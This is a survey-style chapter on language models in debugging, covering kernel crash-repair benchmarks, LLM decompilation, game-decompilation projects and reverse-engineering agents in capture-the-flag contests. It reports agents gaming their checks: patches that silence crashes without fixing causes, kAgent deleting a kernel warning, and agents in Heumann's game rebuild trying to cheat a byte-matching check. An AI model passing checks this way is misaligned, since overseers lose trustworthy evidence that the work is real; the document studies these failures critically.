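*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) tested a related skill, tracking a program's state by reading its code. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, correctly predicted which line would run next 53.8% of the time, but predicted the complete state, including the value of every variable, only 10.6% of the time. Training on records of real program runs raised next-line accuracy to 99.5%. Variable values remained harder to predict, especially several steps ahead.

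*Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025) tested models on the code that a compiler produces between the source and the machine instructions. When asked to simulate this code, the models summarized what whole blocks seemed to do instead of working through the instructions in order. They handled simple programs correctly but failed more often on programs with longer loops and values that depended on each other.

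Both results are old, and today's models would do much better. But the results suggest why a model might understand a stack trace well and still get a field wrong. A trace is mostly names, for which a summary is often good enough, but a pointer with one wrong digit is useless.

The tools in this section mostly spare the model from interpreting raw memory. Alibaba's algorithm extracts the lock graph before the model is involved. Sanna and colleagues give their models the tables that Volatility prints, or the readable text found in a process's memory. Red Hat's server exposes drgn's functions, which already account for the layouts of the kernel's structures. In each case ordinary code does the arithmetic, so the model is more likely to make errors in choosing what to examine and explaining what it finds.

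drgn's *Stack Traces and Mystery Addresses (blk-rq-qos Crash)* could be used for a proper test because it provides the core dump, matching symbols, and a worked solution for a real storage crash that occurred on kernels up to Linux 6.11. A model may have read this solution in training, though, so a benchmark would need many such dumps whose solutions aren't public. Companies have such dumps, but few would be willing to publish their customers' data.

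## From a diagnosis to a working fix

A crash that anyone can reproduce is easier to share than a customer's dump, and it lets researchers test a diagnosis in a different way. The model changes the code it identified as the cause, and researchers rerun the program to see whether the crash returns.

### How a kernel benchmark works

Google's syzbot service continuously tests new versions of the Linux kernel by running unusual sequences of system calls. When a kernel crashes, syzbot publishes the crash report, often with a reproducer that triggers the crash again. Kernel developers discuss the bug in public and post a fix.

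In *KGYM*, Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned 279 of these bugs into a benchmark, on which Wang and colleagues later tested KernelDiag. They kept a bug only if its reproducer crashed both the kernel version where syzbot had found the bug and the version just before the developers' fix, but not the version with the fix.

The model receives the crash report and some source files, and writes a patch for the kernel version just before the fix. The software applies the patch, compiles the kernel in 15 to 20 minutes, and runs the reproducer. If the kernel runs for ten minutes without crashing, the patch passes.

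A patch that passes the test is plausible but not necessarily correct, because the test covers only one input. Ordinary programs often have large test suites that would catch a patch that breaks something else. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of how developers find and fix kernel bugs, points out that the kernel has no comparable suite, and that a wrong patch may cause a deadlock or silently corrupt data instead of failing a test.

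### From under 1% to more than half

GPT-4 Turbo, generating ten patches per bug, did best of the models that Mathai and colleagues tested in 2024. In the unassisted test, a keyword search based on the crash report chose up to three files for the model to read, but for 97% of the bugs it found none of the files that needed changing. GPT-4 Turbo stopped two of the 279 crashes (0.72%).

In the assisted test, the researchers gave the model the files that the developers had changed in their fix. This is part of the answer, and a developer with a new crash wouldn't have it. The model stopped 15 of the crashes, or 5.38%.

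Many of the failures came from writing the patch, not from diagnosing the bug. The model had to use a strict format with correct line numbers, and even with ten tries it produced a usable patch for only 57% of the bugs in the assisted test.

*KAGENT* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent, first released in 2025 as CrashFixer, that tests its kernel patches by rerunning the program that triggers the crash, called the reproducer. The agent writes several hypotheses, each with a cause and a planned fix, and scores them against the evidence. It then writes several patches for a promising hypothesis, discards any that don't compile, and picks the one that best matches the hypothesis. The software builds the kernel and runs the reproducer, and if the crash returns, the agent uses the result to revise its hypothesis or patch. Recompiling only the changed files cut the build time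 from 19 minutes to under three.

kAgent can also read a short list of the functions that ran on the crashing thread. Unlike a stack trace, the list includes functions that had already returned, and adding it raised the number of crashes stopped by about 9%.

On the 117 bugs with the shortest source files, the 2024 method stopped ten crashes. A plain loop of patching, compiling and testing stopped 42 with the older model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding hypotheses, self-checks and several fresh starts raised this to 58, and switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 77. The plain loop produced the largest single gain, though it also let the model replace snippets of code instead of writing a strictly formatted patch.

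kAgent stopped about 65% of the crashes across all 279 bugs when it received the right files. Mathai and colleagues report a rate of 54.5% without that help, but this figure is doubtful. They give 142 as both the number of bugs whose faulty file the agent found and the number it repaired, and the agent is unlikely to have repaired every bug it located.

Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, objected to the disclosed files and to kAgent's price of $21.62 per bug. Their system, RGym, runs on ordinary local machines. It gives the model the stack trace and the commit, or recorded code change, that introduced the bug. Existing software can find that commit for about 75% of syzbot bugs. The researchers used commits that developers had already identified, so the commit is still a hint, but a more realistic one than the disclosed files.

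On 143 memory bugs, GPT-4o stopped 17.5% of the crashes when given only the stack trace and 21.7% when also given the commit. With up to three tries, and a summary of the earlier failures before each retry, it stopped 37.8%. GPT-5 Thinking stopped 43.4% without retries, at a cost of 18 cents per bug.

RGym's test is also stricter. About a third of its bugs don't crash the kernel every time, so a patch that does nothing can pass a single run by luck. RGym therefore runs the reproducer on 26 virtual machines at once. Under this test, the assisted method from 2024 stopped 1.4% of the crashes, compared with 5.4% in the earlier test. The two tests used different bugs, and 1.4% is only two bugs, so lucky passes may not explain the whole drop.

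### Live-kBench and newer crashes

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Live-kBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new crashes to reduce the risk that a model has already seen the fixes. Every week, a program collects newly reported syzbot bugs with their crash reports, reproducers and build settings. It compiles each kernel, tries up to five times to trigger the crash, and keeps the bug only if it can reproduce the crash. The first release has 534 bugs that syzbot reported between April 2024 and December 2025.

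The agent can read and edit the code. It can also call `run_kernel`, which compiles the kernel, runs the reproducer five times and reports whether the crash returned, along with the new stack trace. The final test runs the reproducer 25 times. In the table, a match is a patch that stops the crash and has the same structure and logic as the developers' fix.

| Agent and model | Cost limit per bug | Crashes stopped | Matches |
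|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.60 | 74.2% | 19.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | $5.60 | 70.2% | 14.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Flash | $5.60 | 48.6% | 8.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 75.0% | 15.3% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 72.9% | 14.7% |

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent. Huang and colleagues describe the 74% as a first-try result, but each try was a whole session in which the agent could test and revise its patch. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent called `run_kernel` an average of 1.8 times per session. These tests took about 33 minutes per session, while running the model took under five.

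Gemini 3 Pro stopped 75.0% of the crashes with the tool and 58.1% without it. Huang and colleagues report this as a 29% improvement, which is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 17 percentage points. The share of patches that matched the developers' own rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%, so almost all of the additional successes were patches that did not match. Some of these may be good, but the tool checks only whether the crash has gone, and an agent can pass that check by suppressing the symptom.

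Giving the agent the right files now has a mixed effect. It lowered the share of crashes that Gemini 3 Pro stopped from 75.0% to 69.4% but raised the share of matches from 15.3% to 17.2%. Perhaps an agent that has the right file is less likely to suppress the crash elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues also compared bugs fixed before and after Gemini 3 Pro's training data cutoff at the end of January 2025. Over ten tries, at least one patch matched for 33.0% of the 218 older bugs and 26.3% of the 316 newer ones. The two groups had fixes of similar size and came mostly from the same parts of the kernel. The model may have remembered some fixes, though with so few bugs the gap could also be chance. The 74% for Claude Opus 4.5 covers all 534 bugs, so it isn't purely a result on unseen crashes.

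### A patch that passes and is wrong

One of the bugs from 2024 is a memory leak in the driver for a USB television receiver. The driver allocates a record for the receiver and then requests the device's firmware version. If that request failed, the driver didn't free the record. The developers fixed this by freeing the record in the code that handles the failure.

GPT-4 Turbo's patch frees the record immediately after creating it, before the driver has sent the request. The leak disappears and the patch passes. But the new line runs even when the request succeeds, so a driver with a working receiver would use freed memory. The patch also doesn't fix the root cause, which is missing cleanup after an error.

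Mathai and colleagues criticize the patch more mildly. They object that it uses `kfree`, which is safe only for memory from the matching allocator, but they think the patch could still help a developer find the bug. The crash report shows that the record came from that allocator, so the position of the line is the more serious flaw.

Huang and colleagues found three common patterns in patches that stop the crash without matching the developers' fix. Some return early and skip the faulty code. Some substitute a valid value where the kernel should report an error. Others leave related data inconsistent. In one case, the "crash" was a warning that the kernel prints about itself, and kAgent deleted the warning. People write such patches too, and a reviewer made a similar complaint about Cloudflare's page-cache patch.

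Language models tend to write patches near the crash site, but accepted fixes are seldom there. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Luyao Bai and colleagues (2026) compared 4,986 syzbot bugs with the developers' fixes. The fix was in the same file as the crash site in 77.5% of cases, but in the same function in only 3.1%. A patch that changes only the function that crashed is therefore suspect.

Three groups of researchers have checked passing patches by hand. The third group's system, *CodeMechanic* (2026), repairs memory errors.

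| System | Patches checked | Equivalent to the developers' fix | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kAgent | 79 | 26 | 12 | 41 |
| RGym | 31 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The groups defined "partly right" differently. For kAgent and RGym, it means the patch addressed the right part of the code but not quite correctly. For CodeMechanic, it means the patch safely stopped the reported error but left other problems that the developers had fixed. Even so, in each case about a third of the passing patches were equivalent to the developers' fix, and between a third and a half were wrong. DebugHarness's repair rates may also count some wrong patches as repairs.

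A patch can also block one route to a bug and leave others open. *P2Patch* (2026) covered 101 known security bugs, and in 41% of runs the same bug was still reachable after the system had accepted a patch.

### A patch that differs and is right

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. In one bug that kAgent repaired, the driver for Wacom drawing tablets accepted a device that reported a packet length of zero. The driver then tried to set up a zero-size buffer, and a function that rounds sizes up to a power of two performed an illegal shift. The developers' fix checks for zero in the function that registers the device. kAgent's patch checks for it one call deeper, where the driver allocates the buffer, and returns a different error code. The outer function handles that error, so both patches reject the faulty device. Developers on the kernel mailing list had reached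 the same explanation of the bug.

Live-kBench would probably not count kAgent's patch as a match. Its judge is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which compares the two patches nine times and decides by majority. Variable names may differ, but the structure and logic must be identical. The judge agreed with people on 71 of the 79 kAgent patches they had already checked. It rejected five of the 25 patches that people considered equivalent and accepted three that they did not.

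Huang and colleagues therefore treat the two results as bounds on the share of valid patches, which for Claude Opus 4.5 lies between 20% and 74%. These bounds are approximate, because the judge makes mistakes and a correct patch can fail the crash test. In some unsolved cases, the patch fixed the original crash, but the reproducer then triggered a separate, older bug.

More testing only slightly reduces the uncertainty about how many plausible patches are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews PatchDiff, an audit of 877 plausible patches for Python projects. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fixes. When people examined 77 of these, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

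Symptoms and causes are also harder to separate than the `print_label` example suggests. A null check is sometimes the right repair, and about one in eight of the accepted kernel fixes in *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* adds one. Developers' first patches were not always right either. Of the 1,099 bugs with several patch versions, about a quarter had a revision for correctness and a sixth had one because the first fix was incomplete.

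### Is the diagnosis or the patching at fault?

A model can write a bad patch because its diagnosis is wrong or because it fails to turn a correct diagnosis into a fix. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving the diagnosis leads to better patches. Their system, Kumushi, first varies the crashing input for 12 hours to find other inputs that crash the program, and records which functions run each time. It adds functions connected to the crash through the code, then ranks them all, placing highest those that several independent kinds of evidence link to the bug. An agent reads the top 20 before writing a patch.

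One evaluation compared Kumushi with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 178 memory errors in C and C++ programs, using GPT-5.2 for both. A patch passed if it stopped the original crash and all the variants that 12 hours of further testing produced, without failing the project's tests. Codex produced passing patches for 86.0% of the bugs and Kumushi for 85.4%.

Raters with experience in security research worked out each bug's cause themselves, then judged the patches without knowing which system had written them. Of the 144 bugs for which both systems produced passing patches, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 and Codex's for 39, a statistically significant difference, and had no preference for the rest. They found that 84.9% of Kumushi's passing patches fixed the root cause, compared with 77.8% of Codex's, a difference that could be due to chance. Both shares are far higher than in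 the kernel studies, perhaps because the model was newer, the programs were smaller and the automatic checks were stricter. The raters also accepted any fix for the root cause, even if it differed from the developers' own.

A model can diagnose a bug correctly and then not use the diagnosis in its fix, as Codex did with a bug in the audio library libsndfile. The library decodes one kind of compressed sound in blocks. Each block starts with a short header, and the length of the rest must be a multiple of 4 bytes times the number of channels. In stereo, the header takes 8 bytes and the rest must be a multiple of 8, so a file with 20-byte blocks is malformed, because 12 bytes remain. The library didn't check this, and the decoder wrote past the end of its buffer. Codex stated the missing rule correctly, but after reading more of the surrounding code, it dropped the rule and added bounds checks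 to each write in the decoder, where the crash appeared. Kumushi's patch rejects the malformed file when the library opens it.

Codex did better on a crash in the Ruby interpreter mruby. The crash came from a mistake in mruby's compiler, which had produced faulty instructions long before the interpreter ran them. Kumushi had no evidence that pointed to the compiler, so it added a check at the crash site. Codex wrote its own tool to display the compiled instructions, found a jump that landed one byte off, and corrected the compiler.

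The experiment doesn't fully separate diagnosis from patching. Besides the ranked functions, Kumushi's agent received guidelines on writing good fixes that Codex did not get, and these may account for some of the raters' preference. Kumushi also cost $4.02 per bug on average, against $0.86 for Codex. A fairer test would give Codex the guidelines without the ranking.

### What kernel maintainers accept

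Whether maintainers will accept a patch is a stricter test than any of these. Syzbot now drafts fixes with an AI agent and sends them to a list of human reviewers, who can reject a patch, ask for changes or approve it for the public mailing lists. A reviewer who approves a patch signs it and takes responsibility for it. Nogikh (2026), in *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*, reports that by early August the kernel had merged nine of these patches and maintainers had approved four more. This is a small start, since Syzbot reports around 1,500 findings a year. Nogikh doesn't give the number of rejected patches, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate to compare with the benchmark results.

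## Reading single functions in compiled code

Unlike the people and models repairing those kernel bugs, reverse engineers usually don't have the source code, so they first have to work out what the compiled code does, often one function at a time.

### What compiling throws away

Compiling discards comments, types, most names and much of a program's structure. An optimizing compiler may copy a small function into each of its callers or repeat the body of a loop to save jumps. Function names survive only as symbols, which developers often strip from the finished file. Many different source programs compile to the same bytes, so nobody can recover the original source with certainty.

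Traditional decompilers, such as the free Ghidra and the commercial Hex-Rays, rebuild C-like code by fixed rules. When the rules can't determine a name or type, the decompiler prints a placeholder, such as `undefined4` for four bytes of unknown type or `uVar1` for a variable. Given `*(a1 + 24)` in a function called `print_label`, a language model may have to name `a1`, work out that it points to a customer record with an address field at offset 24, and rewrite the function as code that a person can read and a compiler will accept. The name and the record structure are guesses based on how the program uses the data.

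### How researchers score the result

*SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 53 different measures in 22 papers on this kind of work, most of them variations on a few ideas.

Text similarity compares the recovered code with the original source. Edit similarity, a common version, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and scales the count so that identical texts score 1. It is a poor guide to correctness because naming a variable `client` instead of `customer` lowers the score without affecting what the function does, while a minus sign in place of a plus makes the function wrong but barely changes the score.

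Code recompiles if a compiler accepts it, but researchers test this differently. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, define recompilation as acceptance without manual repair, while *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) allows a model up to 50 rounds of repair. Kohli and colleagues also check whether the rest of the program can call the function. A function fails this check if the model has changed the number or types of its arguments.

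Re-executability, or passing tests, means that the recompiled function returns the expected outputs for a set of inputs. It does not show whether the function is correct for other inputs. *Self-Constructed Context Decompilation with Fined-grained Alignment Enhancement* (2024) describes an early re-executability benchmark of 164 short programming problems translated into C.

The strictest measure is a byte-for-byte match. Researchers compile the recovered function with the original compiler and settings, then compare the machine code with the original, ignoring addresses that are filled in later. A correct function can fail this test if the compiler chooses a different instruction.

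### Naming variables and functions

*DeGPT* (2024) improves a decompiler's output with small edits. According to Kohli and colleagues, it gives GPT-3.5 three roles. A referee reads Ghidra's output and decides whether the function needs a simpler structure, comments or better variable names. An advisor proposes the edits. An operator then compares the meaning of short snippets before and after each edit to decide whether to accept the edit.

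DeGPT changes little as a result. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, ran it with a newer Qwen model, and it removed only 16% of Ghidra's placeholders, while the other systems that rewrite decompiler output removed 40% to 98%. DeGPT also added no fields or types, and almost no functions, that were missing from both its input and the original source.

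It is harder to say how often a model's names are right. Of the 22 papers, only those on DeGPT and Idioms (described below) compare the text of recovered variable names with the originals, a method that can't distinguish a good synonym from a mistake. Other researchers use a second model as the judge. In *DecompileBench*, by Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025), a Qwen model compared pairs of decompiled functions on 12 criteria and generally rated those written by language models higher. Names improved only to a limited extent in accuracy, because the language models sometimes guessed wrongly what a variable was for.

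Giving a function a more descriptive name can break a program. In one published example, Hex-Rays had left an incomplete call to a function named `xmlSAX2ErrMemory`, and GPT-4o mini, asked to tidy the code, renamed the call `handle_xml_memory_error`. The new name is clearer, but no function with that name exists. The compiler only gave a warning, since a missing function might be supplied later, and the program failed when it ran. Gao and colleagues give this kind of renaming as the reason GPT-4o mini's code reproduced the original's behavior much less often than Hex-Rays' own (25.4% against 41.8%), even though it compiled about as often (58.2% against 58.3%).

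### Recovering types and structures

A single function seldom contains enough evidence to rebuild a structure. For example, `print_label` reads the field at offset 24 and may use no other part of the customer record. *Idioms* therefore also gives its model the decompiled code of functions that call the target function or that it calls. The model is trained to write the function and its structure definitions together, so that the two can match.

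Idioms is also the only one of the 22 papers that scores recovered types against the original ones. When Liu and colleagues put each recovered function back into the code it came from, only 2% of Idioms' functions compiled. This is partly due to the test. Idioms' input replaces real names with neutral ones, so the model has to make up names for the functions that the recovered code calls, and these won't match the surrounding code. But an analyst who wants to rebuild a program has the same problem.

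Language models generally tend to invent types. To turn `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` into ordinary C, a model has to supply a field name and a structure that the compiled file doesn't contain. GPT-4o, for example, replaced a plain 64-bit integer with an undefined type, `archive_t`. It also dropped a parameter that looked unused, which broke every call to the function.

Many invented names are harmless. Liu and colleagues manually checked 60 outputs and found that only 12% of the new names had no counterpart in the original or the input. Most renamed a real thing or replaced a project's own helper with a standard function. But among functions from GitHub that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. Difficulty may cause both inventions and errors, though the gap remained among functions of similar length.

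### Rewriting decompiler output as code

LLM4Decompile was an early model trained to write whole functions. Its developers trained DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight programming model, to reproduce original source code token by token. One version takes processor instructions as input and another takes Ghidra's output, and both write the function in a single pass. The training rewards similarity to the original source but doesn't test whether the generated code runs.

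Agent4Decompile (2026) starts from decompiler output and adds a loop in which a script checks the model's code and the model repairs it. Prompts for three separate roles cover errors in syntax, compilation and execution.

Kohli and colleagues compared these and other systems on 500 C functions. They compiled each function for nine kinds of processor at five optimization levels, with and without symbols, which produced 45,000 samples. For systems that work with any model, they used Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google. FidelityGPT looks for known kinds of distortion in decompiler output and corrects them. SK2Decompile uses one trained model to restore the structure and another to choose names. The study measured readability as the change in an automatic score compared with Ghidra's output.

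| System | Compiles and can be called | Passes tests | Byte match | Readability | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% | +0.42 | 0.39 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% | +0.33 | 0.42 |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra | 42% | 26% | 14% | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | 10% | +0.31 | 0.34 |
| LLM4Decompile, from instructions | 14% | 5% | 4% | −0.47 | 0.23 |

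The system that passed the most tests produced text that was nearly the least similar. In a separate experiment on 50 functions, giving the model one round of compiler errors raised the number that passed by about a quarter, but lowered readability by 18% because the model added defensive code to satisfy the compiler. The loop's advantage also depends on knowing how the rest of the program calls the function. Kohli and colleagues assumed this was known, but an analyst might have to work it out.

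LLM4Decompile did poorly when working from raw instructions because its developers trained it on code for ordinary PC processors, and most of the test code was for other kinds. Models that read Ghidra's output do better because that output looks much the same for every processor.

Functions written in languages other than C are much harder to recover. With Gemma 4, 47% of recovered C functions passed their tests in a single attempt, compared with 1% to 13% for C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada. Most of the recovered C++ and Rust functions compiled but had the wrong arguments, so the tests couldn't call them. Asking the model to write C, regardless of the original language, helped. After one round of fixing compiler errors, 27% of the C++ functions passed when recovered as C, compared with 12% when recovered as C++. Each figure is based on only 50 functions compiled at two optimization levels.

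### When readable code behaves differently

*DecompileBench* gave early evidence that readable decompiled code can be incorrect. Gao and colleagues took 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs, put the decompiled version of each back into its program, and ran the program on the same inputs as the original. A function passed if every branch in the whole program went each way the same number of times as in the original. This test can miss a wrong value that doesn't affect any branch, but it covers real programs.

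Hex-Rays passed testing on 41.8% of the functions, GPT-4o on 34.6%, and MLM, a model specialized in decompilation, on 20.0%. The judge nonetheless rated MLM's code far more readable than Hex-Rays'. On the usual scale for such ratings, the gap means that MLM would win about nine in ten comparisons. Two human experts agreed well with the judge on a sample of 30.

Liu and colleagues traced the same problem to the tests. One of their examples, `decode6`, converts a position in a list into a column and row in a grid. It fills the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band takes the remaining width. A grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high has two full bands of 48 cells each and a last band of four columns. Counting from 0, position 100 comes four cells into the last band, which begins at column 12. Those four cells fill the band's bottom row, so position 100 is in column 12 of the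 next row up, row 6.

SK2Decompile's version used one variable for both the normal width, 6, and the width of the last band, 4, so it started the last band at column 2 × 4 = 8 and counted only 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 cells before it. That left 36 cells, or nine rows of four. Nine rows up from the bottom of an eight-row grid is row −2. The code compiled, was easy to read and passed all ten of the benchmark's tests, because none of them reached the last band. It matched the original on 70 of 100 new inputs, while the raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100.

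To get such inputs for other functions, the researchers ran a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs, on the original code. They then ran the original and recovered versions of each function on these inputs and compared their return values and changes to memory. Of 12,133 recovered functions that had passed every test in three standard benchmarks, 4.9% behaved differently on the new inputs, and most of those gave a wrong result without crashing. The true share is probably higher, since the fuzzer can't try every input.

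The gap was wider for 291 functions from real projects on GitHub.

| System | Compiles | Behaves like the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT with Qwen, from Ghidra | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, from Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2, from instructions | 41% | 28% |

LLM4Decompile ranks first among these systems by recompilation, but nearly a third of its compiled functions were wrong. Ghidra's failures are easier to deal with because the code usually doesn't compile, and the compiler error includes the name of a placeholder that a person can look up.

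Liu and colleagues also tested decompilers on 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, each with an input that crashes the original function. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of them, but 25 of those no longer crashed. A security analyst checking that code for the flaw might conclude that the program was safe. Every function that compiled from Ghidra's output still crashed.

Newer models are much better at this kind of work. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the compiled-program challenges in the SRE-Bench benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hobbyists have produced the clearest public evidence of what models can do function by function.

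### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Fans have long rebuilt the source code of old games to fix them, modify them or run them on new machines. Many aim for a matching decompilation, which is C code that compiles to exactly the bytes of the original game. Such a project used to take a group of volunteers years.

One of them, Chris Lewis, has documented work on *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game. A chart on Simon Willison's blog shows that the project went from 20% to 25% matched between early September and mid-November 2025, then reached 45% by December 2. The jump followed a switch to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a script that ran it without supervision, starting with the simplest functions. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* gives the model's instructions for each function, which are to set up a comparison with the original, write C, check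 it and try again, moving on if it makes no progress in more than ten attempts.

Another hobbyist used Claude Code to match 51% of *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, according to gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*.

By October 2026, several much larger projects, including *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo*, had reached major milestones within weeks of each other. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* cautions that models were often finishing work that volunteers had spent five or six years on, and that the tools had also improved.

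Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes spending three months rebuilding "a popular first-person shooter" with AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. The first month's code ran but was "semantically wrong", so Heumann added a byte-for-byte check, which the agents at first tried to cheat. The rebuilt game now includes 99% of the original's functions, and 83% match exactly; the check hasn't confirmed the rest. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens and cost about €1,200 with subscriptions, and that it would have cost at least $200,000 without them.

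The speed has upset some of the people who did this work by hand. On October 15 the site decomp.dev, which tracked these projects' progress, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, accepted that AI helps when people guide and review it, but said outsiders had copied volunteers' unfinished work, completed it with AI and released poor versions first. Koebler (2026) quotes Encounter in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* as saying that progress percentages had become "a hollow numbers game". The site has since disabled its public index but will keep its records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities*.

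### Why exact comparison suits a model

In a matching project, a recovered function passes if it compiles to the same instructions as the original. It then does the same thing for every input, including those that reach the last band of `decode6`. Nobody has to write tests or grade the results, so an agent can work for hours on its own. A game also divides into thousands of functions that the agent can check one at a time, and a failed attempt still shows which instructions differ. The project guide of tangOS decomps describes a tool that orders the remaining functions by their similarity to ones already matched.

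According to Lewis's *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, going from a 99.9% match to a full match may mean trying thousands of small changes to the order of expressions or the use of temporary variables. Lewis used a permuter, a program that makes random changes until one works, but only on functions that were already more than 95% matched. The permuter often produced strange code, such as loops that run once and variables reused for unrelated purposes.

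Matching bytes also don't guarantee that the decompiled code explains the function well. Variable names and comments don't affect the compiled bytes, so a function still matches perfectly if a model names the customer's address field `phone_number`. The names need a separate check, against leftover symbols or by a person who knows the game.

Finally, the method needs the original compiler and its settings. Hobbyists can often identify these for an old console game, but an analyst with unknown malware may not be able to, and then has to rely on tests or on reading the code.

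## Investigating whole programs without source code

Hobbyists rebuilding a game know roughly what it does and can check each function against the original. An analyst with an unknown program has neither advantage. Before turning individual functions into readable code, the analyst must work out which of perhaps thousands matter.

### From an unknown file to a tested answer

Security contests offer a small version of this task. In a capture-the-flag contest, each puzzle hides a secret string called the flag, and players prove that they have solved the puzzle by submitting it. Suppose that an agent receives an invented puzzle program that asks for a password and prints "correct" or "wrong". It might proceed like this:

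1. It surveys the file to learn its format, the processor it runs on, the readable text inside it and the library functions it uses.
2. It disassembles or decompiles the code.
3. It follows the control flow, the branches that decide what runs next, back from the word "correct" to the check that leads there.
4. It recognizes the algorithm. In this program, the check adds 3 to the code of each character and compares the results with twelve stored bytes.
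5. It extracts the conditions that a right answer must meet, which are that the password has twelve characters and that each equals a stored byte minus 3.
6. It writes a script that computes the password, then tests the result on the program.

If the program prints "wrong", the agent has to find which earlier step contained the mistake, so it often goes through parts of the list several times.

### Scoring each stage

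Most tests of such agents count only the flags. An agent that understood the whole check but made a mistake in its script scores the same as one that couldn't open the file. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) divides the work into eight stages and records which ones each agent reached. The stages follow the list above, except that testing the answer and naming the algorithm each have their own stage. An agent therefore gets credit for noticing the added 3 even if it never calls the method a Caesar cipher.

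Fixed rules detect the stages that leave a clear trace, such as a call to a disassembler. A language model checks the record of the run for the four stages that depend on understanding. It isn't shown whether the agent found the flag, and it must quote a specific step for every stage it credits.

To check the language model's scoring, one of the researchers, who has eight years of experience in reverse engineering, independently scored 15 runs. The researcher and the model agreed on 94.2% of 120 decisions overall. They agreed on every decision for the easily detected stages and on 88.3% for the stages that depend on understanding, with the lowest agreement (80%) on extracting the conditions. The model was stricter in six of the seven disagreements. The method looks sound enough for comparing groups of runs, though 15 runs is a small check.

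The study tested nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 88 puzzles. It took 27 from picoCTF, a contest for high school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. Every model used the same harness and tools. Solve rates ranged from 0.447 for GPT-5.3 Codex to 0.624 for Claude Opus 4.7. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. The small GPT-5 nano reached 0.565, against 0.547 for the full GPT-5 and 0.488 for the later GPT-5.4. But these gaps amount to a few puzzles, and each model tried each puzzle only once, so the differences could be chance. The best and worst models differed by only about 15 puzzles.

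Codex found the fewest flags but reached the most stages on average. It used the tools well and wrote working scripts, but it often stopped before combining the results into an answer, and it gave up in 98% of its failures.

### The comprehension bottleneck

The table shows how many runs on the harder NYU-CTF puzzles reached each stage.

| Stage | Solved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 100% | 99% |
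| Disassembly or decompilation | 64% | 82% |
| Control flow understood | 54% | 54% |
| Algorithm recognized | 76% | 46% |
| Algorithm named | 44% | 21% |
| Conditions extracted | 49% | 19% |
| Solver built | 81% | 54% |
| Flag accepted | 100% | 0% |

Failed runs did at least as well as solved ones at understanding the program's control flow, but fell behind at recognizing the algorithm. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is comprehension rather than the early survey or the final script. The table supports this, but an obscure algorithm is harder to recognize and also makes a puzzle harder to solve, so some of the gap reflects the puzzles rather than what the agents did. A run can also succeed without completing every stage, since about half of the solved runs never stated the conditions.

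On the easy picoCTF puzzles, the pattern was reversed. The models recognized the algorithm in 95% of failed runs and 77% of solved ones, probably because in many solved runs they found a shortcut and skipped the analysis.

Half of the 852 failed runs exhausted their budget, and in another quarter the model gave up. Some models therefore got a second attempt with a budget of $5 per puzzle instead of $3, more rounds of planning, or, for Codex, an instruction to persist. These attempts solved only 10–15% of the failed puzzles. The benefit of the changes may be even smaller, because a second attempt without them might have solved some of the same puzzles, and the paper doesn't report one. But $5 isn't much more than $3, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from a far larger budget.

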